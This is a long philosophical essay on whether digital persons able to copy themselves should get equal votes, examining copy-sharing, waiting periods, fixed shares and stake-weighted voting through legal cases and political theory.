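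Suppose a town of 100 voters rejects a measure by 60 votes to 40. One of the 40 is a digital person, who makes 30 copies of itself and calls for a second ballot. The copies start with the original's memories and opinions, so they vote as it does, and the measure passes by 70 to 60. Nobody has changed their mind, and every voter still has one vote. If an opponent can also copy itself, 11 copies will reverse the result, 71 to 70. From then on, the town's laws depend on who can pay for more computers to run copies on.

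By copying itself 30 times, the original got the same result as if it had cast 31 ballots, which the law would not have allowed. It gained power over its neighbours without persuading any of them. But if the copies are persons, 70 people want the measure and 60 do not, so one could argue that the larger number should win. The copies also have to obey the town's laws. The neighbours' complaint is about what the original did, and it is not obvious that the copies should lose their votes because of it.

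### Calo's choice between copying and voting

In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, the American legal scholar Ryan Calo (2015) imagines an AI system that announces it is self-aware, which nobody can disprove. It has read *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), where the US Supreme Court called procreation "one of the basic civil rights of man", and claims the right to copy itself, the only way it knows to reproduce. The copies expect to count towards representation in Congress and eventually ask to vote. Calo thinks that giving the rights to reproduce and vote to beings who can copy themselves indefinitely would overwhelm the system of government, so he asks which right we would take away.

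He did not try to answer. He argued that scholars who pick one manageable question about conscious machines, such as whether we could switch one off, avoid the harder ones. He also saw little reason to expect human-level AI in the foreseeable future, a forecast that has held up less well than the dilemma. In *Keynote Address*, a 2018 talk, Calo put the same choice to an audience of lawyers and said that granting both rights would let somebody "vote early and vote often".

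The choice is less stark than Calo presents it, because a society could let digital persons both reproduce and vote, with limits on each, and still give them roughly the rights humans have. In *Skinner*, the Court struck down a law for sterilising repeat offenders, but it did not decide that anyone may have any number of children at any speed. No human has ever had a right to create adult voters, either.

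Bostrom and Shulman write that once it is possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. If it does neither, they argue, whatever reproduces fastest in the short run will override the values of the existing electorate. Their claim also applies to minds that are not copies of each other. A political party could build 30 minds with different memories and personalities that agree only about a measure being voted on, and a rule about exact copies would not stop it.

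### Is there a number to count?

Any rule about copies needs a way to count them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that one person, one vote assumes that persons are separate and easy to count. Whatever makes someone the same person over time, a human citizen has one continuous body, and officials can count bodies. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar find it hard to see a clear answer to how many persons there are when a system can copy itself and merge with its copies. Shulman and Bostrom also leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running in a second place. The 31 voters in the town would be owed 31 votes if each copy is a new person, and perhaps only one if they are all the original.

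In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2023) imagines a mind much like a human's that is one individual on Monday and divides into a thousand duplicates on Tuesday to do different tasks. On Wednesday they recombine into one individual with all their memories. On Thursday it divides again, but this time 200 of the duplicates go on to lead separate lives and never return. Giving each duplicate a vote would let the being choose the winner of an election by dividing just beforehand. But if all the duplicates share one vote, the 200 who want their own lives will have almost no say unless they merge back, which for them might resemble a death sentence.

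An election needs only a reasonable convention for counting voters, though this is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the right number of votes follows from the number of persons. Countries set a voting age even though nobody can say exactly when a child becomes an adult. One convention would count only those who have lived separately for some time. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar give a reason for it when they say that a person has the two moral powers over a whole life, so an AI instance lasting a few minutes might have feelings without clearly being a person. Under such a rule, Tuesday's thousand would still be one voter on Wednesday, and the 200 who stayed apart would in time become 200 voters. The exact period would be arbitrary, as a voting age is, and somebody would always be just short of it.

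### Limits on making copies

Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing any such arrangement by asking whether we could endorse it for non-digital minds in similar circumstances. They think that if people could put garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes, societies would restrict how fast people reproduced. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would probably change so that elections did not depend on who could afford the most "voting-clones". If we would accept these rules for humans, similar ones may be acceptable for digital persons.

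The test is useful because it exposes rules that rest only on a dislike of machines. But a rule can pass easily if one imagines being only the neighbour about to be outvoted, so to apply the test fairly, one also has to imagine waking up as the thirtieth copy.

The simplest rule is to restrict copying. Shulman and Bostrom mention two ways to restrict human births. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet a child's needs, or the state might issue a limited number of permits. For copying, a bond would protect the welfare system but not elections, since a rich party could post as many bonds as it liked. A government issuing permits would be tempted to favour its own supporters. The limit would also have to be strict, because copies can make copies. If every digital person, including each new copy, made one copy a year, one voter would become 1,024 in ten years.

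Enforcing limits on copying would be intrusive. Bostrom and Shulman think society would need to be able to monitor privately owned computers, though they suggest that a digital inspector could do this and then forget everything except whether it had found a crime. Some people would make illegal copies anyway. Deleting those copies would kill persons, and taking away their votes would punish them for what their maker did.

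Humans who could duplicate themselves would probably accept some limit on copying, but not every way of enforcing it. Many people who thought China had too many births in the 1980s were still appalled by its forced abortions and sterilisations. Restrictions would also prevent harmless copying. A digital doctor might want to split into 30 after an earthquake, treat 30 patients at once and merge again in the evening. If the worry is about elections, it makes more sense to regulate the copies' votes than to restrict copying. Limits on numbers would still be needed for other reasons, such as keeping an equal stipend large enough for a human to live on.

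### One vote shared among the copies

Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that someone who makes duplicates might have to share their voting power with them. In the town, the original and its 30 copies would each have 1/31 of a vote. Together they would add one vote to those of the other 39 supporters, so the measure would fail by 60 to 40, as it did before the copying. The original would gain no voting power by copying itself, but it could still make as many copies as it likes for other purposes.

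Each copy would also remember deciding to make copies under this rule. Bostrom and Shulman compare closely related AI instances to the stages of one person's life. We hold someone responsible at 50 for what they did at 25, so a group of copies might also share certain rights and duties. This makes the shared vote fairer than it first looks. It cannot justify a permanently shared vote, though, because democracies do not let people give up their votes for life, even if they remember agreeing to it.

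Splitting one vote among the copies is a problem because they may grow apart. Twenty years later, one is a nurse in another part of town, another has become religious, and several dislike each other. Suppose that 20 of the 31 have come to oppose the measure. This moves the count from 60–40 to about 60.6–39.4. Each of them has about 3% of a vote, so a human neighbour's vote is worth 31 of theirs. That is about six times the inequality that reserving a third of the power for humans would create if there were ten digital persons for each human. If one of the 31 makes 30 more copies, each member of the new group has 1/961 of a vote.

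Making copies share one vote also gives people a way to take votes from their enemies. If someone stole an opponent's files and made 99 copies, the opponent would be left with a hundredth of a vote. Lawmakers could exempt victims of theft, but they would then have to decide what voting rights to give the 99 copies, who are adults and have done nothing wrong.

Identical twins begin as a single embryo, but nobody proposes giving them half a vote each. However, nobody creates twins to win an election, and twins are not born with the same political opinions. A human duplicate made the day before a vote would be much less like a twin, and asking the two to share one vote that day seems fair. After 20 years of separate life, they would be very like twins, and sharing a vote would no longer seem fair. Vote sharing would therefore be acceptable for humans only if it were temporary.

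### A waiting period

A society might instead make every new digital person wait before voting. In his talk, Calo hints at a difficulty when he asks whether an AI system that wanted to run for president would have to wait 35 years. Human age limits exist mainly because children are immature, but a copy of an adult is mature at once. The wait would need another purpose, such as making it useless to create voters for a particular election, or giving the copies time to become different people. Immigrants are a better comparison than children. Most countries require adult immigrants to live there for some years before they can become citizens and vote, and few people think this insults them.

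Unlike the shared vote, a waiting period would also work against a party that built 30 dissimilar minds, because it would apply to all newcomers, not only copies. But it only delays the effect of making voters. If the town makes newcomers wait five years and the copies have not changed their minds by then, the measure passes by 70 to 60 in the sixth year.

A longer wait would give more protection but exclude more digital persons from voting. If the digital population doubled every year and newcomers waited 18 years, only about one digital person in 262,000 could vote, compared with half under a one-year wait. Many might never vote, because economic pressure could lead to older minds being deleted and their hardware given to newer ones, as Shulman and Bostrom expect.

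It is also unclear whether the wait should be measured in calendar years or in years as the digital person experiences them. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run thousands of times faster than human ones. A person who thinks 1,000 times faster than a human would experience 18 calendar years as 18,000. If the law counted experienced years instead, the wait would end in less than a week and protect nobody. Since the purpose is to protect elections, which take place on human calendars, calendar time seems the better measure, and that is a reason to keep the wait to an election or two.

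A waiting period and a shared vote work better together. Copies could share the original's vote at first, and each could receive a full vote after living separately for, say, five years. Every copy would then have some say from the start, and nobody could win next month's election by copying themselves. Humans who could duplicate themselves might well accept this rule for themselves and their duplicates. A patient faction could still outgrow the others over decades, so the society would probably also need a loose limit on growth. It would also have to decide whether to count waiting copies when distributing seats, as Calo's AI expects. If it did, a data centre full of new copies could gain its district extra legislators before any of them had cast a ballot.

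### Shares fixed at an early date

The most drastic remedy is to fix everyone's share of power before the copying starts. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) proposes something like this for a group of democratic countries that together build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match humans at most intellectual work. The note argues that the first project to build AGI might become powerful enough to be a world government in practice. If the project's voting rule were one person, one vote, the country whose population grew fastest could seize power, either with digital citizens or with children born from artificial wombs and raised by robots. One vote for each country would avoid this, but would give each person in about 100 small countries at least 100 times the voting power of an American. Forethought therefore prefers to give countries weighted votes,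 with weights that do not change as populations grow.

The proposal fixes shares between countries but doesn't guarantee human power, because a digital citizen could have the same vote as a human in the same country. Forethought supports it only tentatively, and admits that the weights could eventually become very disproportionate. It wants the arrangement to be temporary, with countries bound to renegotiate it after some years, as the founders of the satellite organisation Intelsat were.

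Fixed shares would also leave factions free to compete within each share by copying themselves. When MacAskill and rosehadshar (2026) reposted the note on a forum as *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a reader replied that the faction that grew fastest inside a democracy could take control of it. That faction would then control the country's fixed share too. A fixed share for humans would have the same problem. If humans held a third of the seats, digital factions could still copy themselves to win more of the other two-thirds, and the digital persons who copied least would lose.

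If a constitution fixed the shares of humans and digital persons in this way, votes that were equal on the chosen date would become unequal as the digital population grew, as they do under any fixed share. Every digital person who arrived later would have a vote that counted for less than a human's, even if they had never copied themselves.

Humans would hardly accept fixed voting shares for themselves. If every family's share had been fixed in 1900, people with many cousins would now have a tiny fraction of a vote. Alabama's outdated districts similarly diluted the votes of people in growing cities. Fixed shares are easier to defend as a temporary agreement among countries that might otherwise fight. But an agreement to renegotiate the shares helps only if those who have gained from the old ones can't block new ones.

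### Digital persons who have made no copies

All these rules govern how new votes are created, and they could apply to humans as well. If someone scanned a human brain and ran it on a computer, the result could be subject to the same vote-sharing and waiting rules as any other copy. A guaranteed human weight goes further because it reduces the vote of even a digital person who never makes a copy.

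Defenders could say that such a person still has a power that humans lack. A digital voter who can threaten to make a thousand copies may get concessions without making one. Inspectors might also be unable to tell who had been copying, particularly on private computers in other countries, and the law often uses rough categories when it cannot judge individuals. A voting age of 18, for example, excludes some 17-year-olds who understand politics better than their parents. Finally, a mistake might be permanent, because a faction that copied its way to a majority could repeal every rule against copying. Humans might therefore want protection before anyone had broken the rules.

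These points have some force where enforcement is very poor, but I do not think they justify a permanent discount. Unlike a 17-year-old, who soon turns 18, a digital person would never outgrow the reduced vote. We also do not reduce people's votes in advance because they have other powers they could abuse. Rich people can buy votes more easily than poor people, and democracies respond by banning vote buying rather than by reducing rich people's votes. If a rare gene let some humans duplicate themselves, we would regulate duplication, and it would seem plainly unfair to cut the votes of carriers who had never done it.

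Being digital also does not guarantee that a person can be copied. Schwitzgebel notes that some AI systems might depend on processes too fragile or uncontrollable to duplicate. Like a human, a digital person of that kind could not copy itself to produce 30 voters.

A discount also does little to stop copying. Suppose the original in the town is the only digital voter and its vote counts for a fifth of a human's. To pass the measure, it needs 105 copies instead of 21. If computers are cheap, it will make them, while a digital person who follows the rules loses four-fifths of a vote for nothing. Schwitzgebel makes a related objection to giving AI systems 15% of a vote when there is a 15% chance that they are persons. If they are persons, the rule makes them second-class citizens, and enough of them could still decide an election.

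The best argument for a discount is the fear of permanent capture, and it supports making the rules on copying hard to repeal. Those rules would protect digital persons from one another as much as they would protect humans. Humans could still become a minority if the digital population grew within limits that humans would accept for themselves, but copying would then give humans no reason to object to being outvoted.

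## Whether vulnerability or higher stakes can justify extra weight

Humans might still have a reason to object if they lost every vote. Some defenders of political equality think that people who always lose have too little power even if their votes are equal, and that fairer rules would give them more. On this view, extra weight for humans could restore equality instead of violating it. A related argument is that humans have more to lose in some decisions. They need food and clean air, which digital persons can do without, so perhaps humans should have more say when these are at risk.

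### Losing every vote

Christiano distinguishes being a persistent minority from being tyrannized by a majority. A majority may sincerely try to treat a minority well, but by standards the minority doesn't share. Indigenous peoples have often been in this position. Christiano thinks people have an interest in correcting for one another's biases and in living in a world that makes sense to them. People who always lose votes can do neither, and he sees this as a limit on the authority of democratic decisions. A well-meaning digital majority might, for example, give every human excellent virtual entertainment but keep closing parks because it didn't understand why people value walking in them.

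In *The Tyranny of the Majority* (1994), Lani Guinier argued that majority rule is fair when majorities rotate. People can accept losing today if they may win tomorrow, and winners will hold back if they may soon lose. A majority that never changes has no such reason to hold back. One of her examples was a mostly white high school in Chicago where seniors listed their favourite songs and the most popular were chosen for the prom. The Black students' choices never won, and they held a separate prom. Guinier's main proposal was to give every voter the same number of votes, to spread out or concentrate as they chose. She did not ask for extra votes for Black people.

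The US Supreme Court had suggested a different remedy in *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938). The Court normally defers to legislatures on economic matters, but in a footnote Justice Harlan Fiske Stone wrote that prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities" might stop ordinary politics from protecting them, and that courts might then need to examine laws more closely. A discrete minority is easy to identify, and an insular one keeps mostly to itself.

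Humans could well be a "discrete and insular" minority, the kind described in footnote four of United States v. Carolene Products (1938). But the footnote is about prejudice, and a digital majority could outvote humans without being prejudiced against them. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman also pointed out in 1985 that discrete and insular groups find it easier to organise than scattered ones, so they often bargain better. Eight billion humans with similar needs might bargain quite well. The footnote also suggests only closer scrutiny by judges, which would leave everyone's vote equal.

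### The power of numbers

*Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021), by the political theorist Arash Abizadeh, goes further and argues that political equality itself sometimes requires unequal procedures. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Political equality requires people to have equal power over decisions, and votes of equal weight may not be enough for this.
2. A voter has more power if many others are disposed to vote the same way, even if the voter has no control over them.
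3. Where language, race, class or something similar shapes how people vote, members of a persistent majority have this advantage on one issue after another.
4. Equal votes therefore leave each member of a persistent minority with less power.
5. So political equality can require institutions that favour the minority, such as federalism.

Abizadeh's essay *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?* describes a council in which a party with 60% of the votes leaves parties with 30% and 10% no power. But power is more than the chance of casting a decisive vote, because voters in a large majority bring about the result together even though no single vote is decisive. In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, Abizadeh (2025) gives the example of three assassins who push a car over a cliff when any two would have been strong enough. Each helped to kill the person inside, even though the car would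 have gone over without any one of them.

Abizadeh would compensate voters who keep losing only if they form a persistent minority, whose members must share a position in society that shapes their votes. Libertarians and Bolsheviks may lose every election because few people agree with them, and equality does not entitle them to extra power. Humans would probably qualify as a persistent minority, since having a body affects what they want from a government.

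In *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, Ingham and Kolodny (2023) doubt that the individual members of such a minority have less power. They imagine 2,000,001 white voters who always vote for white supremacy and 1,000,000 Black voters who always vote against it. The Black voters plainly have a complaint, but a white voter who changed sides would lose just as they do. Showing that he has more power requires assuming that whatever changed his mind would have changed other white voters' minds too. Ingham and Kolodny compare this to crediting a man with power over the weather because he prays for rain only when the forecast predicts it. By the same reasoning, if he had prayed on a dry day, the forecast must have predicted rain, so it would probably have rained.

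They also describe five voters, one of whom belongs to a minority. Suppose the other four outvote her four times in five, and the rest of the time two of them join her and she wins three to two. She usually loses, but whenever she wins, her vote decides the result. Abizadeh's measure gives a vote more credit when it belongs to a smaller winning side. By that measure, she has more power than someone who usually wins four to one. Humans who won only close votes might be in a similar position.

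Abizadeh's later paper suggests the reply that people can have power without doing anything. Suppose a government keeps business taxes low so that owners will not move abroad. One small owner who cannot move for family reasons benefits too. If owners came to prefer higher taxes and better schools, the government would change its policy and he would again get what he wanted. Abizadeh calls this power rather than luck, because the results keep following the preferences of people in the owner's position. A digital voter in a permanent majority would have the same advantage. But if this owner alone came to want higher taxes, he would not get them, so the objection about the man who prays for rain still seems good.

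The complaint about always losing does not depend on which side of this argument is right. Ingham and Kolodny suggest that the minority could object to never getting what it wants, to the policies themselves, or to having less power as a group. The last of these most directly supports extra votes. Ingham and Kolodny add that power between groups may matter especially in societies with a history of injustice between groups. If humans had owned digital persons before giving them the vote, that history would be a reason to favour digital persons.

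Using extra votes to equalise power also has a practical problem. Suppose 8 billion humans and 80 billion digital persons vote as two blocs that always disagree. If each human ballot counts as nine votes, humans always lose. If it counts as eleven, they always win, and if it counts as ten, every vote is a tie. No weighting lets the two groups take turns winning, and the problem is worst when a minority would never win under equal votes. Federalism can do better because it lets different groups be the majority in different places.

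### When humans would keep losing

Humans would not necessarily keep losing votes because they are outnumbered. If there are ten digital persons for every human, humans are 9.1% of voters. If they all vote the same way, they decide the result whenever digital persons split more closely than 55 to 45. For example, if 43.2 billion digital persons oppose a law and 36.8 billion support it, the votes of 8 billion humans in favour raise its support to 44.8 billion, and it passes.

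A united human vote is decisive when the gap between the two digital sides is smaller than the number of humans. With a hundred digital persons per human, the digital vote has to be closer than 50.5 to 49.5. With a thousand, it has to be closer than 50.05 to 49.95, so humans would hardly ever be decisive.

Even then, humans could often get what they wanted. Suppose that every possible split among digital persons is equally likely, from everyone in favour to everyone against, and that humans form their view independently. With ten digital persons per human, a united human vote would decide one issue in ten. Humans would win 55% of the time, since they would need only 45% of digital persons to agree with them. With a thousand digital persons per human, they would still win just over 50% of the time.

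A digital person would do better under the same assumptions. The larger digital side would contain three-quarters of all digital persons on average, so a typical digital voter would win about 75% of the time. This is the kind of advantage Abizadeh has in mind. But humans who win 55% of the time are not a persistent minority. They would become one only if digital persons usually voted together and against them.

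Voters could divide into humans and digital persons. Copies of the same mind would start with the same opinions, and companies might train millions of minds in the same way. The two groups might well take opposite sides on a choice between growing food and running computers. But digital persons might disagree with each other about religion, work or foreign policy as much as humans do, and some of them might share the humans' view.

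Disagreement among digital persons would not always make humans powerful, however. Suppose that digital voters belong to three disciplined parties of 31, 26 and 23 billion, and that all 8 billion humans support a fourth. A majority requires more than 44 billion votes. Any two digital parties can pass a law, but humans and one digital party cannot, so the human party's votes never change the result. Humans get what they want only when at least two digital parties want it too.

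Extra votes would change this abruptly. If each human ballot counted double, humans would have 16 billion of 96 billion votes and still never affect the outcome. If each counted five times, they would have 40 billion of 120 billion. They could then win with any one digital party, while the digital parties could beat them only by all voting together. Humans would go from the weakest party to the strongest, so guaranteeing them a third of the votes could easily overcorrect the original inequality.

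### Power in proportion to stakes

Another defence of unequal votes is that some people have more at stake in a decision than others. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) propose that people's power in any decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. A person's stake is how much the choice between the options would affect how well their life goes, and strong feelings alone do not increase it. Where stakes are roughly equal, the rule gives everyone an equal vote, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey think is usually reasonable in national elections.

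They argue that equal votes can be disrespectful when stakes are very unequal, because people with little to lose can overrule people with a lot to lose. They also think democracies already roughly follow their rule. A town decides local matters without asking the rest of the country, and each of us decides alone what to believe.

The rule has a simple mathematical justification. If people vote for whichever option is better for them and each vote is weighted by the voter's stake, the side with the larger total stake wins. The winners therefore gain more than the losers would have gained from the other option. The same reasoning applies if a society gives extra weight to the gains and losses of the worst off. The society still needs a vote, because officials may know how much a decision matters to someone without knowing which option that person would prefer.

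Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023) study the same idea formally in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*. They examine how much worse for total welfare the winning option can be than the best one when a voting rule has little information about what people stand to gain or lose. Without further assumptions, this loss has no limit, since 51% of voters might gain almost nothing while 49% lose nearly everything. They show that weighting votes by stakes makes it possible to put a limit on the loss.

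Humans would often have more at stake in clean air because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, digital minds need not suffer from pollution. Suppose a chip factory wants permission to release a gas that damages human lungs. Each human would lose 20 years of life, and cheaper chips would give each digital person a benefit worth one extra month. A human then has 240 times as much at stake, so a human vote should weigh 240 times as much as a digital one. If there were ten digital persons per human, humans would win by 24 to 1 under this weighting but lose by 10 to 1 with equal votes.

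A deletion law could reverse the stakes, giving digital persons more to lose than humans have to gain. Suppose the owners of data centres want the right to delete outdated minds and run newer ones in their place. Each digital person would lose 20 years of life on average, and each human would gain cheaper services worth as much as one month of life. If votes are weighted in proportion to stakes, a digital person's vote should then count 240 times as much as a human's.

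| Decision | One human's stake | One digital person's stake | Relative vote weight by stakes | Relative vote weight if humans have half the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of the gas | 20 years | 1 month | 240 | 10 |
| Deletion law | 1 month | 20 years | 1/240 | 10 |
| Date of a public holiday | 1 day | 1 day | 1 | 10 |

If humans always had half the power, they could block the gas, but their votes on the deletion law would weigh 2,400 times as much as their stakes justified. If humans had a third of the power, the deletion law could pass with the votes of all humans and just over a quarter of digital persons. Those digital persons might be the newest ones, who would not expect to be deleted soon.

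Brighouse and Fleurbaey would measure stakes separately for each pair of options. They oppose averaging stakes over many decisions, which someone might use to defend a fixed human share as reasonable. They think it would be a mistake to treat a person who has a great deal at stake between A and B, and almost nothing between B and C, as having a medium stake in both choices. In the table, averaging would not favour humans anyway, because the two groups' stakes balance out and everyone would have an equal vote.

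Elections bundle many issues together, and either humans or digital persons might have more at stake in the whole bundle. A digital person who could live for centuries has more life to lose than a human of 70, and one who thinks a thousand times faster than a human would experience far more in each year. If stakes included all of this, the proportional rule might give humans less than an equal vote. Supporters of a human guarantee who appeal to stakes would have to accept that result.

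The rule also gives humans no firm protection when their votes weigh more. With more than 240 digital persons per human, the factory could release the gas, because the digital persons' many small benefits would outweigh the humans' lost years. Giving greater priority to the worst off would only raise this threshold, since a large enough digital population could outweigh any finite priority.

In a dispute over farmland, who has more at stake depends on why digital persons want the land. If they want to cover it with solar panels to think slightly faster, humans have far more at stake. But Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. The same supply would then keep either one human or 120 digital persons alive. If those digital persons would otherwise be switched off for good, everyone's life is at stake. With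 equal votes, the human would lose by 120 to 1. Most people would want the state to find more energy before holding such a vote.

Somebody would also have to measure the stakes. A digital majority doing so might underestimate how much a forest matters to humans, and humans might exaggerate how much a small tax would hurt them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey admit that measuring stakes requires a theory of justice, and they offer their principle as a general guide without claiming that a state could apply it exactly. Angell and Huseby also favor weighted votes, but in *The All Affected Principle* they defend another criterion because they think Brighouse and Fleurbaey's faces serious objections.

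A state can also make stakes more equal. Brighouse and Fleurbaey acknowledge that their rule might seem to give poor people more votes than rich people, but reply that a more equal society would have much less need for this. Likewise, if every human living among digital persons were sure of food, clean air and medical care, human lives would be at stake in fewer votes, and humans would have less reason to ask for extra weight.

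### Who would be more vulnerable?

Humans would have weaknesses that are hard to remove. They think slowly, take years to grow up, and have only one body. They might also be unable to compete for work. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if companies keep making digital minds until a mind's wage barely covers its costs, wages could fall below what a human needs to live.

Digital persons would be vulnerable to whoever controlled the hardware they ran on. The owner of a computer might pause someone for a century, delete them, or copy them to get another worker. An employer could replace a worker who complained with a copy made before the complaint. Shulman and Bostrom also note that obsolete digital minds might earn too little to survive. Many digital persons could be adults who are able to live for a very long time but can expect to die within months.

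The ability to edit minds would threaten elections as well as individuals. If owners could rewrite digital persons' opinions, a few hundred owners might control 80 billion votes. Humans would then have good reason to fear the digital majority, although its members would be victims too. Giving humans extra votes might offset some of the owners' power. Banning such editing would be better if the state could enforce it, because a ban would protect both humans and digital persons.

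Rawls's account of fair cooperation assumes that people are roughly equal in power. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar trace this equality to ordinary facts about human life, such as that people have bodies, die, and cannot be in two places at once, which may not apply to artificial persons. But they leave open whether such persons would be more powerful, and note that others could harm or destroy them in different ways.

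One could argue that if humans were no longer roughly equal in strength to their neighbours and could not resist them by force, the constitution should make up for some of that lost power with a political guarantee. Such a gap in strength is a good reason to worry, but extra votes protect people only while the stronger side obeys the law. Humans would hardly need the votes if digital persons were reliably fair, so a guarantee would help most if digital persons obeyed the law but tended to favour themselves within it.

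This middle case is realistic because it also describes most human voters. So digital persons would have the same reason to want protection from humans who owned the computers.

### Vulnerable and privileged minorities

A minority can fear majority rule because it might lose something its members need, or because it might lose advantages it should never have had. White South Africans were about an eighth of the population in 1990 and owned most of the country's farmland. Many of them sincerely feared majority rule, but their fear did not entitle them to keep what apartheid had given them. Levitsky and Ziblatt likewise distinguish rules that protect ethnic, linguistic or religious minorities from rules that protect minorities that are already powerful, such as armies and monarchies.

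Dahl doubted that anyone had a good principle for choosing which minorities to protect. No test will settle every case, but a minority has a stronger claim to special protection if:

1. it could lose something its members need, such as food or safety, and not only an advantage over others;
2. it has little power outside elections, such as control of land, computers, courts or weapons;
3. it keeps losing because of its members' place in society, and not because few people find its proposals convincing;
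4. equal votes and ordinary legal rights would not protect it well enough.

Humans would do badly on the second test while they still owned most of the computers. They might still need protection from a law that poisoned the air, but that need would not justify their owning the machines that digital persons run on, because in giving up those machines they would mostly lose power over other people. Their claim to extra weight would be strongest if they had lost their property and their work, and the courts had stopped protecting them.

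Humans would not all be equally vulnerable, either. A human who owned a data centre might be one of the most powerful people in the world, while a farmer might depend on digital voters for water. A guarantee for all humans would give extra weight to both of them, but none to digital persons who depended on an obsolete chip made by a single factory.

A majority can be vulnerable too. Most South Africans under apartheid were Black, but the white minority controlled the government, the army and most of the land. Digital persons could be in a similar position while humans owned the computers they run on. An equal vote would be one of the few peaceful ways for them to change this, and giving human votes extra weight would make that change harder.

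## Whether founding circumstances can justify unequal power

Arguments from vulnerability or stakes can come to favor the other side as circumstances change. Defenders of a human guarantee might therefore prefer to appeal to how the society began, which cannot change. Humans might argue that they agreed to share a society only on condition that they kept a certain amount of power, that they were there first, or that they created the digital persons and were free to set the terms. These arguments can fail for different reasons, because only the first depends on both sides having willingly agreed.

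### The bargain behind the US Senate

In *Reynolds*, the US Supreme Court rejected the US Senate as a justification for Alabama's plan to give each county one senator, because the original states, unlike the counties, had been independent. At the 1787 Constitutional Convention, large and small states deadlocked over representation, and the union might never have formed without a compromise. The small states gave up some of their independence and got an equal vote in the Senate. Alabama had created its counties to help it govern, and it decided how many there were and what powers they had.

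Warren also denied that the founders meant the Senate as a model for state legislatures. The Northwest Ordinance, passed in 1787, the same year the Constitution was drafted, guaranteed settlers in new territories representation in the legislature in proportion to population. 36 states originally based both houses of their legislatures wholly or mainly on population.

One could turn the history of the Senate into a general defence of unequal power:

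1. Before they joined, each party could have stayed independent.
2. The smaller party would not have joined without more power than its numbers gave it.
3. Both parties preferred joining on those terms to staying apart.
4. So neither can complain that the terms are unequal.

This argument is reasonable for states but less convincing for the people who live in them, because a bargain can satisfy everyone who negotiated it and still wrong people who were excluded. In 1790 Virginia had about 13 times as many people as Delaware, and about two in five Virginians were enslaved and had no part in the bargain. The same convention produced the three-fifths rule for House seats, which also helped to hold the union together.

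Warren conceded that nearly three-quarters of today's states were never independent. The US government set up Wyoming as a territory in 1868 and made it a state in 1890, so Wyoming, like an Alabama county, had no independence to give up in exchange for equal Senate votes. Warren thought the original compromise still set the Senate apart. This is sound as law but weaker as a moral argument. James Madison, who had opposed equal votes for the states at the Constitutional Convention, later defended them in *The Federalist* as the lesser evil.

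### Would digital persons be like states or like counties?

The first digital persons would probably come into existence on human-owned computers, under human-made laws. They would have no earlier independence to go back to, and refusing the terms might mean being switched off. So the first step of the argument would fail. Digital persons would be more like Alabama's counties, which had to take what the state gave them, and humans would be more like the state of Alabama than like Delaware.

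Humans and digital persons could still strike a real bargain if both sides were free to refuse. Suppose digital persons founded their own country, ran it for 50 years and then considered a union with a country of humans. The humans might insist on half the seats in one legislative chamber, and the digital persons could say no and carry on as before. If they agreed, the terms would be hard to call an insult. But the extra representation would belong to a country, not to a kind of person, so a digital person living in the human country would share in it and a human who moved to the digital country would lose it.

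Some philosophers think fair terms of cooperation depend on what each side could get without cooperating. Shulman and Bostrom note that on some theories of this kind, humans who were much more powerful than digital minds would be entitled to a correspondingly large share of resources. Elsewhere in the paper, they worry that weighting interests by bargaining power comes close to "might makes right". The argument also supports giving humans extra power while they can still switch digital persons off, when they do not yet need it. Once digital persons are stronger, it supports giving the extra power to them instead.

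### Whether voters can agree to unequal votes

If digital persons voted for the guarantee themselves, the lack of an original bargain might not matter. In *Lucas v. Forty-Fourth General Assembly of Colorado* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court considered unequal districts that voters had approved. In November 1962 Coloradans voted on two state constitutional amendments. One based the lower house on population but left the state senate much as it was, so that counties with about a third of the people could elect most of the senators. The most populous senate district had about 3.6 times as many people as the least populous. The other amendment would have based both houses on population. Voters adopted the unequal plan by 305,700 to 172,725, or 64%, and rejected the equal one by 311,749 to 149,822. Even in the counties around Denver, whose residents' votes counted for less under the unequal plan,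 a majority preferred it.

A lower federal court upheld the plan. Its judges reasoned that Coloradans had chosen minority power in a vote where every ballot counted the same. They added that voters could undo it the same way, since a modest petition could put an amendment on the ballot. The Supreme Court reversed the decision by six votes to three. Warren wrote that a majority of voters cannot deny an individual's right to an equal vote, any more than they can vote away other fundamental rights.

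Warren also doubted that the result showed what people wanted. Under the existing system each Denver voter had to choose eight senators and 17 representatives from one long ballot, and the equal plan would have largely kept this. Some people may have rejected the plan because they disliked the long ballot, not because they opposed equality. A referendum among digital persons could mislead in the same way. If a single proposal offered them protection from deletion and a fifth of a vote each, a large majority in favour would mainly show that they wanted to live.

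A majority can bind dissenters on taxes and war but not on the weight of their votes. The best explanation is that dissenters have reason to accept losing because their votes counted equally, and they lose that reason if the majority can make their votes count for less. A Denver resident who supported the plan could perhaps waive her own claim to an equal vote, but not her neighbour's.

Still, the lower court's point about repeal has more moral force than Warren allowed. People who can end an inequality whenever they like, by an equal vote, ultimately remain equals. As Judge Doyle of the lower court objected, this is little comfort to a single dissenter, because changing a constitution takes a mass movement. But a digital majority that freely gave humans extra votes, and could take them back at the next election, would hardly be anyone's inferior. This guarantee would give humans little security,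 though. The more easily digital persons could withdraw it, the better their consent would justify it and the less it would protect humans.

### Binding people who arrive later

Even unanimous consent loses force as people arrive who never gave it. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living and that one generation cannot bind the next. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any time would be dead within about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should lapse after that long.

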